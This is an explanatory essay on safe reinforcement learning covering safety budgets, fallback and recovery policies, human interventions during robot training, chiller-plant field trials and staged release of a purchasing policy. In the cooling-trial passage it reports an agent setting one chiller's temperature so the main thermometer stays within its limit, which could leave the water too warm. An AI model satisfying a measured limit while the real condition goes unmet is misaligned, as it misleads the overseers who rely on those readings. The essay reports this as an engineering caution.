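A fallback policy helps only if it takes over early enough. If the purchasing agent has over-ordered for six weeks, the base-stock rule will stop ordering, but six deliveries will still arrive. The program that decides when to switch must therefore predict how much harm will follow even if the fallback takes over immediately.

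| Limit | Robot arm | Purchasing system | What engineers must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | Push with at most 50 newtons | Spend at most $10 million a week | A value that is safe in every situation |
| Filter | Stay 2 mm above the components | Cut an order to fit the warehouse | Which states are unsafe and what each action will do |
| Fallback policy | Lift the gripper slowly and stop | Order up to a set stock level | A trusted policy and the harm to expect after it takes over |

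### The safety budget

To decide when predicted harm is too high, engineers need a measure of harm and a limit on it. The standard approach gives each step a cost as well as a reward. For the robot arm, the cost might be 1 for every step on which the force exceeds 40 newtons. The safety budget, d, is the most expected cost that a policy may cause in an episode, and the agent's task becomes:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

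Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, define a policy as safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget, and look for the safe policy with the highest expected return. They note that this permits a few unsafe actions, because the budget covers the whole episode.

Keeping cost separate from reward means that no amount of reward can justify going over the budget. It also spares the designers from choosing a penalty by trial and error. A common family of algorithms chooses the penalty automatically by maximising

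J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

The algorithm raises the penalty λ (lambda) while the policy exceeds its harm budget and lowers it while the policy is under. But λ rises only after the policy has caused too much harm. Yang and colleagues say that one such algorithm, SAC-Lagrangian, finds a safe policy only at the end of training and may be unsafe until then.

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often promise only this, that the finished policy will meet the budget. Meeting it throughout training is a much stronger requirement:

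J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n = 1, 2, …, N

Here π_n is the policy that controls the system in episode n. Suppose the budget is 10 per episode, and the expected cost is 50 in each of the first 100 episodes and 8 from then on. The final policy is within budget, but by episode 100 the total cost is about 5,000, five times what the budget allowed. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but with a real arm the laboratory has already paid for the damage by the time the policy meets the budget.

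An agent can't meet the budget from the first episode without some prior knowledge of what is dangerous. Yang and colleagues get this knowledge by training a "guide" in a controlled environment where accidents are acceptable. The guide receives the costs but no reward for any particular task, so it can help with many tasks. In the real environment, the guide collects the first data, and a "student" policy starts by imitating it and gradually becomes independent. A guide for the robot arm could practise on scrap motherboards.

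They prove that a guide that is safe in the practice environment will also be safe in the real task if the real budget is at least as large as the practice one and the practice environment captures everything that affects future harm. Scrap boards that bend more than new ones would break the second condition.

### How SOOPER decides who acts

Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER to stay within the budget throughout training. It starts with a cautious fallback policy from a simulator or past records. Several neural networks learn to predict what the real system will do next, and SOOPER uses the amount of disagreement among their predictions as its measure of uncertainty.

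Before each action, SOOPER makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of future cost:

Q(s, a) = expected sum of γᵏ × (c_k + λσ_k), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here c_k is the cost k steps from now, σ_k is the uncertainty at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ now sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the learned policy's action a now and that the fallback policy chooses every action after that. The learned action runs only if

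C + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

where C is the cost so far in the episode and t is the current step. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6, and there is no discounting. If the estimate for the learned action is 3, the total is 9 and the action runs. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the fallback policy acts instead. The learned action runs only if, according to the estimate, the fallback could take over immediately afterwards and finish the episode within budget.

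SOOPER allows more actions as the agent learns. Suppose the estimate of 5 consists of 3 for predicted harm and 2 for uncertainty. After more episodes, the networks' predictions about similar actions differ less, and the uncertainty falls to 0.5. This lowers the estimate to 3.5 and the total to 9.5, so SOOPER allows an action it would have blocked earlier.

Between real episodes, the agent practises on the networks' predictions, where it can try dangerous actions safely. A practice episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can collect more reward itself. A bonus for uncertain actions encourages it to collect informative data. When the researchers removed the early endings in two simulated tasks, the agent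 kept incurring high costs because its practice no longer taught it to stay clear of the limit.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands a second, and both its motors and the cameras tracking it had delays. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost that rose with speed, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The fallback policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repeats, the trained policy earned roughly twice the fallback's reward on average, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. The policy also improved within the budget when the fallback came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving.

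This is good evidence that the method can work on fast hardware, but five repeats are too few to estimate well how often it fails. If each repeat had a 30% chance of going over budget, all five would stay within budget about 17% of the time.

### What the guarantee covers

SOOPER guarantees with high probability that its expected harm stays within the budget in every episode. The guarantee requires a fallback policy that is safe from the start and that, from any state, is expected to cause no more harm than the best policy that meets the budget. A rule such as "lift the gripper and stop" may not meet the second condition. If the gripper is holding a card that is half inside its slot, lifting could tear the slot off the board.

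The uncertainty estimates must also be calibrated, meaning that the real system always falls within the stated margin of error. Neural networks trained on the same records can agree with each other and all be wrong. If none of the recorded motherboards had a bent pin, the networks may confidently predict the wrong result for a board that has one. The method tolerates some error. In simulation, it stayed within budget when the researchers added random disturbances of up to an eighth of each action's range. The fallback policy had not trained with these disturbances.

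The theorem applies to training in episodes, with a reset after each one, so it doesn't cover the purchasing system. Calling each quarter an episode wouldn't help, because the surplus from March would still be in the warehouse in April. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem limits the expected total cost, not what happens at any given moment. Suppose a cracked motherboard has a cost of 1,000 and nothing else has a cost. A budget of 10 then allows, on average, one cracked board in every 100 attempts, or 19 a day at 1,900 attempts a day. To expect no more than one a day, the engineers would have to set the budget at about 0.5. A limit on average cost is unsuitable for harm that must never happen, such as crushing a hand, so the arm still needs a fixed cap or a physical barrier.

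The theorem also discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, damage at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same damage at the start. Engineers who use long episodes should therefore also check the undiscounted cost, as Wendl and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Recovery policies

A recovery policy is a narrower kind of fallback that brings the system back to a safe state and then returns control to the learning policy. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train simulated walking robots. The designers define a safe region around an upright standing pose. Whenever the robot leaves the region, the recovery policy takes over, often for many steps, and brings it back. The region starts small and grows during training.

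The researchers compared SafeExplorer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, over ten runs on each of three robots. During training, PPO's agents fell 255 times as often as SafeExplorer's on a two-legged runner, 43 times as often on a four-legged "ant" and 21 times as often on a model of the Unitree Go1, a robot dog. SafeExplorer's final reward was at least as high as PPO's.

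These figures apply only if a recovery policy already exists, and developing one could cause many falls. The recovery policy also fails sometimes. On the ant, 8.7% of its takeovers ended in a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues aim to make falls rare but don't promise to keep them within a budget.

Takeovers also distort what the agent learns. PPO treats every action in its data as chosen by the policy it is updating. If the recovery policy rescues the robot and the episode goes well, PPO credits the learning policy for actions it didn't choose. SafeExplorer counts the reward from the whole episode but credits it only to the steps where the learning policy acted. It also trains the learning policy to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries. A common alternative weights each recorded action according to how likely the learning policy was to choose it. On the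 ant, this method lost 40% of the reward. It also doesn't work with a deterministic recovery policy, because the calculation needs a probability for each action.

SafeExplorer trains the walking policy to perform well with the recovery policy in place, and the recovery policy is meant to remain after training. Removing it at release would mean running the walking policy in a setup that nobody had tested.

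Engineers can let the agent learn a recovery policy instead of supplying one. Daneshmand and colleagues describe an earlier method in which a robot learns to reset itself while it learns the task, and gives up an attempt when it predicts that it couldn't return. This suits machines for which nobody knows a good recovery, but the recovery policy is also only partly trained during learning and will fail most at the beginning. Li and colleagues avoided some of these failures on their real robot arm by preparing its recovery policy before online training, but others still occurred. SOOPER offers a stronger guarantee than these methods but needs a fallback policy that is already safe.

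### What limits cost in lost learning

An agent learns nothing directly about actions that a limit always blocks. Suppose 150 customers a week want the product that costs $12 and sells for $20, but a cap limits the agent's weekly order to 120 units. The retailer loses 30 sales a week, or $240 of margin. Sales records don't show this unmet demand, so the agent can't learn from them that the cap is too low.

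The choice of fallback policy also affects learning. Wendl and colleagues gave a simulated robot a smaller target than its cautious policy had trained on. With a fallback that only braked, the robot stayed within its safety budget but learned more slowly than with SOOPER's trained fallback, because braking doesn't guide it toward the target. Agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes.

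On a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, making SOOPER more pessimistic by weighting uncertainty more heavily made it more reliably safe but slightly reduced its reward. The reward lost by using the fallback should decline over time. Wendl and colleagues found that SOOPER used the fallback less as training went on, and they prove that, under their assumptions, the average reward lost per episode shrinks toward zero.

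### Cooling two commercial buildings

An industrial trial combined all these kinds of limit. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies tested a learning agent on two chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. One plant served part of a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

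Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. It had no simulator, so it learned on the real plants and retrained every day on all the data it had collected. About 5% of its actions were exploratory.

The agent had to obey 59 limits on its actions, such as a minimum water temperature. A program could check these exactly, so it removed every action that broke one. Another 24 limits applied to sensor readings, which depend on the future. For each of up to 100,000 candidate actions, ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit u, the program kept an action only if

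μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction and σ measures how much the networks disagreed. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. An action with a predicted maximum of 44.2°F passes if σ is 0.5, because the sum is 44.7. If σ is 1, the sum is 45.2 and the program removes the action. From the actions that were left, the agent usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty.

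Trane's existing rule-based controller was the fallback policy. It ran each plant by default, and the agent could take over only after an operator switched it on. Control returned to the rules automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or if no allowed action remained. The researchers or Trane could also switch the agent off at any time, and an operator then had to switch the agent back on.

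The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and discarded the first two hours after each switch. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the mixed-use building.

The existing controllers had been improved before the trials, so savings compared with an ordinary plant might be larger. But the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, so savings across a full year with a hot summer could be smaller.

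The agent kept most sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as reliably as the existing controller, but this was not guaranteed. The limits also depended on the sensors being accurate. At times one chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main one, and the agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main thermometer would read 45°F. This was sensible if the main thermometer was correct, but if it was reading too low, the water would have been too warm even though the readings stayed within the limits.

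Some limits were too tight. In certain conditions they contradicted each other and left the agent with no allowed action. The researchers also found that the existing controller had taken useful actions that the agent's limits forbade, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits. Engineers on other projects can run the same check before training by finding which of the existing controller's past actions the proposed limits would have blocked.

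Past records from the existing controller were not much help in training because that controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied some settings. The networks learned to predict energy use while ignoring the agent's actions. Although the researchers had about ten times as much data from the old controller, they eventually trained only on the agent's own data. A fallback policy that was always in control would have prevented the agent from collecting it.

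### Learned cooling after 2022

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two trials as live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Learned control of cooling has spread since those trials, but some of the main projects avoid exploring on live equipment.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its agent in a simulator because learning online could have let servers overheat. In a pilot that began in 2021, the agent controlled the airflow in one data-centre region and cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. By 2024 Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

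Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained their policy on past records instead of in a simulator. It ran in a commercial data centre in China for 2,000 hours during 2024. The operator first allowed it to control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. Relative to the servers' consumption, the units used 14% to 21% less energy than under the conventional controllers, and no temperature went over its safety limit. The measurement left out the chillers that supplied the units' cold water, so the saving for the whole cooling system may have been different.

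In January 2025, Trane Technologies bought BrainBox AI, which makes automatic heating and cooling controls. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that BrainBox AI's system reduced energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses and the companies planned to install it at more than 30 other sites. This shows commercial demand for automatic cooling control, though not necessarily for agents that explore.

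Trane's newest research uses model predictive control, in which a program predicts the results of many possible plans, carries out the first step of the best one and plans again. An earlier paper, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describes a simple model that could safely regulate a large data centre after a few hours of learning. According to Trane Technologies (2026), its version cut energy use by up to 19% in early tests while respecting limits on comfort and on how often equipment switches on and off. The company calls the work exploratory and plans field trials next.

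## Human supervision while a robot learns

A force cap can keep a robot arm from cracking a motherboard, but the arm still has to learn how to seat a memory card. In many laboratories, a person helps prevent damage and teach the task during training. The operator watches the arm, takes over when it gets stuck or is about to do something harmful, and then hands control back. Researchers call this takeover an intervention, and the learning algorithm can train on what the operator did.

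### A training session with HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues used to teach a robot arm to insert memory cards, relies heavily on human interventions. To intervene, the operator steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob they can push and twist in any direction.

The session begins with training the success classifier. The operator guides the arm through the task about ten times and presses a button whenever the memory card is in its slot. This takes around five minutes and produces about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The finished classifier was right 97% of the time on this task. Because the classifier supplies the only reward, a false success teaches the arm to leave the card outside the slot. The researchers therefore add examples of any images it misclassifies.

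Next, the operator records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations. The program stores them in a separate buffer from the arm's own experience and draws half of every training batch from each buffer. Otherwise, thousands of early failures would far outnumber the successful demonstrations in the training batches.

Before the arm starts exploring, the engineers also cap its force by limiting how far its target can be from the gripper, as described earlier. Softening the controller's spring instead would make the arm less accurate. The distance limit bounds the force at

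k_p × Δ + 2 × k_d × Δ × f

Here k_p is the spring's stiffness, k_d is its damping, Δ is the largest distance allowed and f is the number of control cycles per second. The stiffness term is the steady push, which was 50 newtons in the earlier example. The damping term covers the worst case, in which the target jumps from one side of the gripper to the other within one cycle. With a hypothetical damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre, a 10-millimetre limit and 1,000 cycles per second, this term reaches 2,000 newtons, though only for about a millisecond. The guaranteed force limit is therefore much higher than the steady one.

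The arm then begins to practise, starting each attempt from a slightly different position. The operator can take over at any step, several times in one attempt if needed. The program stores the operator's actions in both buffers but the policy's own actions in only one, so the algorithm trains on corrections more often. Early on, the operator intervenes often and at length to show how to finish from different positions. Later, brief corrections are usually enough.

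Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the arm explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this inflates the value estimates and can make training unstable. This probably happens because awkward positions lead to success in the recorded data, even though the policy couldn't yet recover from them by itself.

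Training on the memory card task took 90 minutes. The arm moved for 53 of those minutes, recording 32,000 steps at ten steps a second. Resets, pauses and computing took up the rest.

### Results and the comparison with imitation

The trained policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for 11 of the tasks and 6 hours for the other, which was fitting a flexible timing belt with two arms.

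Luo and colleagues compared these policies with ones that only imitated people. For most tasks they used HG-DAgger, in which the policy copies demonstrations, tries the task, and then copies the operator's corrections too. HG-DAgger had the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of help. For two fast tasks, where corrections were impractical, the imitation policies learned from demonstrations alone.

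| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with HIL-SERL | Success with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 100% | 95% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |
| Average of all tasks | | 100% | 49.7% |

The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies. Imitation copies the operator's hesitations, while discounting in reinforcement learning favors policies that finish sooner.

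Corrections made a large difference on some tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm never succeeded on any of the three tasks the researchers tried. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never fitted the dashboard panel. It learned to flip an object in a pan every time, though, so corrections aren't always necessary.

Other laboratories have had less success with HIL-SERL. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 81% over five tasks, including 85% for a memory card, which in this version also had to latch. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), HIL-SERL closed a bin in 93% of attempts but never managed to hang a decorative knot on a hook. The arm in that study could move objects up to 30 centimetres in each direction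 and rotate freely, which gave it far more to explore. The perfect scores probably depend partly on a small workspace.

Luo and colleagues also tracked the intervention rate, the share of time steps on which the operator controlled the arm, averaged over the latest 20 attempts. It fell to zero during training with HIL-SERL but did not fall steadily with HG-DAgger. A run of 20 attempts without help could be luck, so the 100 unaided attempts after training are better evidence.

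### What a policy can learn from a takeover

Suppose the gripper is three millimetres left of the slot and the policy commands it to push down. The operator takes over, moves the gripper right and then pushes down. The algorithm can use this correction in several ways.

A learning algorithm can copy the operator's action, as HG-DAgger does. The policy learns to repeat that action from the same position, which works well if the action was good. HIL-SERL instead uses the recorded action as experience. It gives the action credit if a reward follows, so the policy can later replace it with a better one.

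The takeover is also a sign that the policy had just done something wrong. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RLIF that gives a negative reward when an intervention begins. The arm becomes less likely to push down from that position, but it still has to learn that it should move right. The operator needs to recognise trouble but doesn't have to be good at fixing it.

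Finally, the algorithm can learn a preference, namely that moving right is better than pushing down. Zhao and colleagues give HAPO as an example. Preference methods commonly give each action a score, g, and model the chance that a person prefers the operator's action to the policy's as

1 / (1 + e^−(g_operator − g_policy))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for the operator's action gives 88%. Training adjusts the policy to widen that lead. This assumes only that the operator's action was better than the one it replaced, whereas copying assumes it was the best one available. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that treat interventions as signals had been tested only in simulation or on fairly simple real tasks.

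### Late, inconsistent and unskilled operators

If an operator takes half a second to react, an arm receiving ten commands a second carries out five more after its mistake. A gripper moving at five centimetres a second travels 2.5 centimetres during that delay. A penalty given at the moment of takeover therefore applies to the wrong command, and later updates have to propagate it back to the mistake. If the policy copies the operator's correction, it learns how to recover from the mistake but not how to avoid it.

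Some movements are too fast for a person to correct. In one HIL-SERL task, the robot had to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, and each attempt lasted at most two seconds. Luo and colleagues used 30 demonstrations and no interventions for this task.

Operators are also inconsistent, often at the most difficult moments. Zhao and colleagues analysed 20 demonstrations of the knot task and found that people moved similarly when picking up the knot but varied widely when they had to place it precisely. If an operator sometimes approaches the hook from the left and sometimes from the right, a robot that copies the average of the two movements will run straight into it.

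Their method, SiLRI, copies the operator more closely where the operator is consistent. A network estimates the operator's average action β(s) in each state, along with how much those actions vary. Training then minimises

[−Q + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

where π(s) is the policy's action and Q is its estimated return. The weight λ(s) rises when the policy strays further from β(s) than the operator's own variation allows. When λ is 9, copying gets 90% of the weight. When it is zero, only the estimated return matters.

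SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, SiLRI succeeded every time after an hour of training, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as it trained on more poor interventions. A version of SiLRI with a fixed weight on copying interventions also got worse as poor ones accumulated, which supports the explanation that copying caused the decline.

The researchers also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task where the arm pushes a T-shaped block. The skilled operator finished in 99 steps and the unskilled one in 125. Averaged over one training run with each operator, SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time and HG-DAgger about 63%, and HG-DAgger's results varied much more. Two runs per method are too few to separate the effect of the operator's skill from luck, but the results point in the same direction as those from the knot task.

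Zhao and colleagues found that when operators took over to correct every minor mistake, the robot learned more slowly and its policy came to depend on help. They wrote a standard procedure for when to intervene, so that operators' habits wouldn't skew comparisons between methods.

### Practice and corrections in RECAP

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses practice and corrections for different purposes. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots.

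The robot makes a batch of attempts, some alone and some with an expert who can take over. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and the engineers retrain the model on all the data so far. The policy stays fixed while the robot works, so the engineers can test each version before using it. By contrast, HIL-SERL sends new versions of the policy to the arm during the session.

Every step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. A second network, the value function, therefore learns to predict roughly how many steps remain. RECAP judges an action by what happens over the next 50 steps, or one second:

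A = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

A is called the advantage. If the network predicts 600 remaining steps now and 500 one second later, A is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If it fumbles and the prediction rises to 620, A is −70. The program labels actions "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and the model trains on both kinds with the labels as part of its input. When the robot works, the program always sets the label to "positive".

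The program labels every human correction positive, whatever its advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections, but they acknowledge that experts can't guarantee consistent quality and that taking over is disruptive. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption will sometimes cause problems. Physical Intelligence's shorter account, *π*0.6* (2025), says that corrections suit obvious mistakes, but the robot has to practice to become faster and more consistent.

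| Task | Attempts alone | Attempts with corrections | Change in successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Make espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assemble boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled |

Failures roughly halved for varied laundry and espresso compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Box assembly got slower after the first round before improving in the second, so a retrained policy can be temporarily worse than the one it replaces.

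The T-shirt result shows that practice alone can help. On that task, the policy became nearly as fast as the expert, which made useful corrections difficult. The experiments on the other tasks don't separate the effect of corrections from that of practice. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of attempts. According to the main text, this needed no interventions, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned alone.

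Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) published the work under the same title at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July and reported the same main gains.

### AgiBot's factory pilot

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, says this kind of learning already works in a factory. Its chief scientist is Jianlan Luo, the lead author of the HIL-SERL study. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes a pilot on a production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer Technology. AgiBot said the robots learned new skills in tens of minutes instead of weeks and completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation.

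These are company claims. The article doesn't include the number of attempts, so the 100% figure could describe 50 parts or 50,000. It also omits the length of operation, any comparison with the existing line, how often people intervened and whether anything broke. AgiBot described the conditions as "near-production", so the pilot is better evidence of manufacturers' interest in trying the method than of its reliability in routine use.

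### The operator's time

At an intervention rate of 30%, the operator controls the arm for 36 minutes of a two-hour session but has to watch for the full two hours, because nobody knows in advance when the arm will need help. Halving the rate to 15% reduces the time spent controlling the arm by 18 minutes but doesn't reduce the time spent watching it.

Much of a supervised training session may produce no data. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot learned to insert an Ethernet cable faster than people could do it by remote control. Training took two hours, but resets and other overhead left only 15 minutes of robot data. If a person had to stay throughout, each minute of data would take eight minutes of that person's time.

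Longer tasks require more supervision time. RECAP's box assembly used 360 attempts with corrections in each round. If each attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed in testing, experts would spend 60 hours supervising each round, not counting the time needed to label results and reset the robot.

A company can spread the work by having several robots collect experience for one shared policy, which researchers call fleet learning. Every robot can learn from one robot's mistakes, but a bad update also reaches all of them. RECAP used this approach with three or four robots.

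One operator might supervise several robots if they rarely needed help at the same time. Suppose one person watches four robots, and each needs help on a share p of its steps, independently of the others. At least two need help at once for this share of the time:

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

With p at 30%, this happens 35% of the time, so the operator would often have to leave one robot in trouble to help another. With p at 10%, it still happens about 5% of the time, or six minutes of a two-hour session. Real robots would probably need help at the same time more often than this, because a shared policy tends to have the same weaknesses on every machine.

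Watching also becomes harder as the policy improves, because an operator who has had nothing to correct for half an hour may react slowly when the arm suddenly moves toward someone's hand. In *Trial without Error*, a trained classifier replaced the human supervisor after a few hours. Robotics researchers are now trying something similar.

### Automating the supervisor

Deng and colleagues argue that operators spend most of their effort on attempts that aren't dangerous but are going nowhere. Their program, UniIntervene, watches for this lack of progress. A network predicts what the current action will lead to and gives the result a value V between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the task is complete. The program then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate ε:

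R = (1 − V) × Σ γᵢ × (ε − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in value at a recent step, and γᵢ is a weight that shrinks for older steps. As an invented example, suppose ε is 0.02 and every weight is 1. If V stays at 0.3 for five steps, R is 0.7 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.07. If V rises by 0.02 a step, R is zero. The policy keeps control while R stays low, so a brief setback as the gripper adjusts its hold doesn't trigger a takeover.

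When R gets too high, the program searches its memory of past interventions for a similar situation and finds a better state that the robot reached afterwards. A recovery policy then steers the arm toward that state. This policy is related to the fallback policies described earlier, but it is meant to restart progress and is not guaranteed to be safe.

Across five tasks, humans intervened in 14.6% of steps with UniIntervene, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 88%, compared with 81%. Interventions fell on every task. The gain in success is less certain because each method had only 20 test attempts per task, or 100 in total, which gives the seven-point difference a standard error of about five points.

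UniIntervene can act too early or too late if its value estimates are poor, and it has little to draw on in situations missing from its memory. It may also miss a dangerous action that looks like progress. For example, the estimated value can keep rising as an arm moves quickly toward the slot, until the card hits the board. Deng and colleagues still rely on a person for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

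Lin and colleagues, from the same laboratory, went further with UniIntervene++. Its supervising program learns from results when to use the learning policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, or a planner that combines ready-made movements such as opening the gripper. The program also leaves the policy unassisted for short periods, which it lengthens as the policy improves, because reliable help could otherwise hide how much the policy had learned.

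During training, people controlled the robot for only 0.77% of steps, but people and automated help together controlled it for 56%. The average success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for both HIL-SERL and UniIntervene. When the researchers removed the ready-made movements on two tasks, the policies never succeeded. Engineers who adopt this system therefore do less supervision but have to program those movements.

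On a task where the arm moved a ring from one place to another, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% over 131 minutes of training, while its unaided success rate rose from zero to 88%. People controlled the arm for 0.3% of about 82,000 steps, or roughly 25 seconds, but someone still had to be available as a safety override for the rest of the training.

### Why a low intervention rate doesn't prove safety

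None of these studies includes damaged parts, near misses or injuries among its measures of performance. Luo and colleagues come closest by reporting that a computer started up after the robot had assembled its parts, which they take as a sign that training had not damaged the components. One working computer is some evidence of this, but it doesn't show how often the arm nearly broke something. Li and colleagues' study of failure-aware learning, described earlier, is more informative because they counted the failures that a person had to repair.

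The intervention rate can't replace such a count. If the arm cracks a board before the operator can react, the accident doesn't add to the rate. A slow operator can therefore have a lower rate than an alert one but more broken boards. The rate also measures time spent intervening rather than danger. Ten seconds of routine realignment count as 100 steps, while half a second spent preventing an injury to someone's finger counts as five. In UniIntervene++, human takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the arm could enter unsafe states, so the 0.77% may include many of the most dangerous moments.

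Comparisons of intervention rates between studies are unreliable too. HIL-SERL's rate for wiping a whiteboard was 30.5% in Deng and colleagues' experiments and 63.1% in Lin and colleagues', although both used the same model of robot arm. Differences in the set-up or in the operator's habits could explain the gap. Within one project, if the task and the rules for taking over stay the same, a falling rate is useful evidence that the policy needs less help, especially if it also succeeds more often unaided.

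To judge safety, a laboratory would have to record why the operator took over each time, how hard the arm was pushing, and whether it would probably have caused damage. It should also inspect the parts after each session, because a part may develop a hairline crack without anyone intervening.

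## Releasing a purchasing policy in stages

A buyer supervising a purchasing policy can't correct mistakes as quickly as a robot arm's operator, who can take the controls within a second or two, because a bad order looks much like a good one until the deliveries arrive. The retailer can use staged release, limiting how much a new policy controls and giving it more products only after it passes a test.

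| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on later records | A policy that only suits the months it trained on | How suppliers and customers would react to its orders | It does no better than the current system |
| Run beside the current system without acting | Missing data, software faults, absurd orders | The results of its own orders | Nobody can explain an order or a weekly bill outside the expected range |
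| Control a small random share of products | Real sales, stock and deliveries | Rare events, slow changes in customers' habits, effects of scale | Surplus stock or empty shelves pass a limit set beforehand |
| Widen | Strain on warehouses and suppliers | Events that haven't happened yet | The gain over products still on the old system disappears |
| Keep a way back | Whether the old system can still take over | Nothing can recall stock that has already arrived | A rehearsed switch back fails |

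### Testing on later records

The cheapest way to test a purchasing policy is to replay records from after the training period. Setting aside some products from the same months is not enough, because a heatwave or port strike in those months affected the products in the training set too. *DeepStock*, the paper on Alibaba's purchasing system, describes a test of policies trained on 50,000 product histories from July to September 2024 and scored on 5,000 histories from February to April 2025.

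Engineers should check a policy's worst weeks as well as its average, since it can beat the current system overall and still run out of stock before a holiday. If they keep adjusting the policy until it does well on the later records, those records have become training data, and the engineers need newer ones to test it.

### Estimating results from logged decisions

Replay works because engineers can calculate how a different order would have changed stock. It doesn't cover the supplier's response to that order, which they can't calculate. Importance weighting avoids the need for that calculation by giving more weight to the parts of the records where the old system happened to act as the new policy would have.

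Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the basic method. A record of H decisions gets the weight

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / π_old(a_H|s_H)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and π_old(a|s) is the same probability for the old policy. Engineers multiply each record's return by its weight and average the results. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

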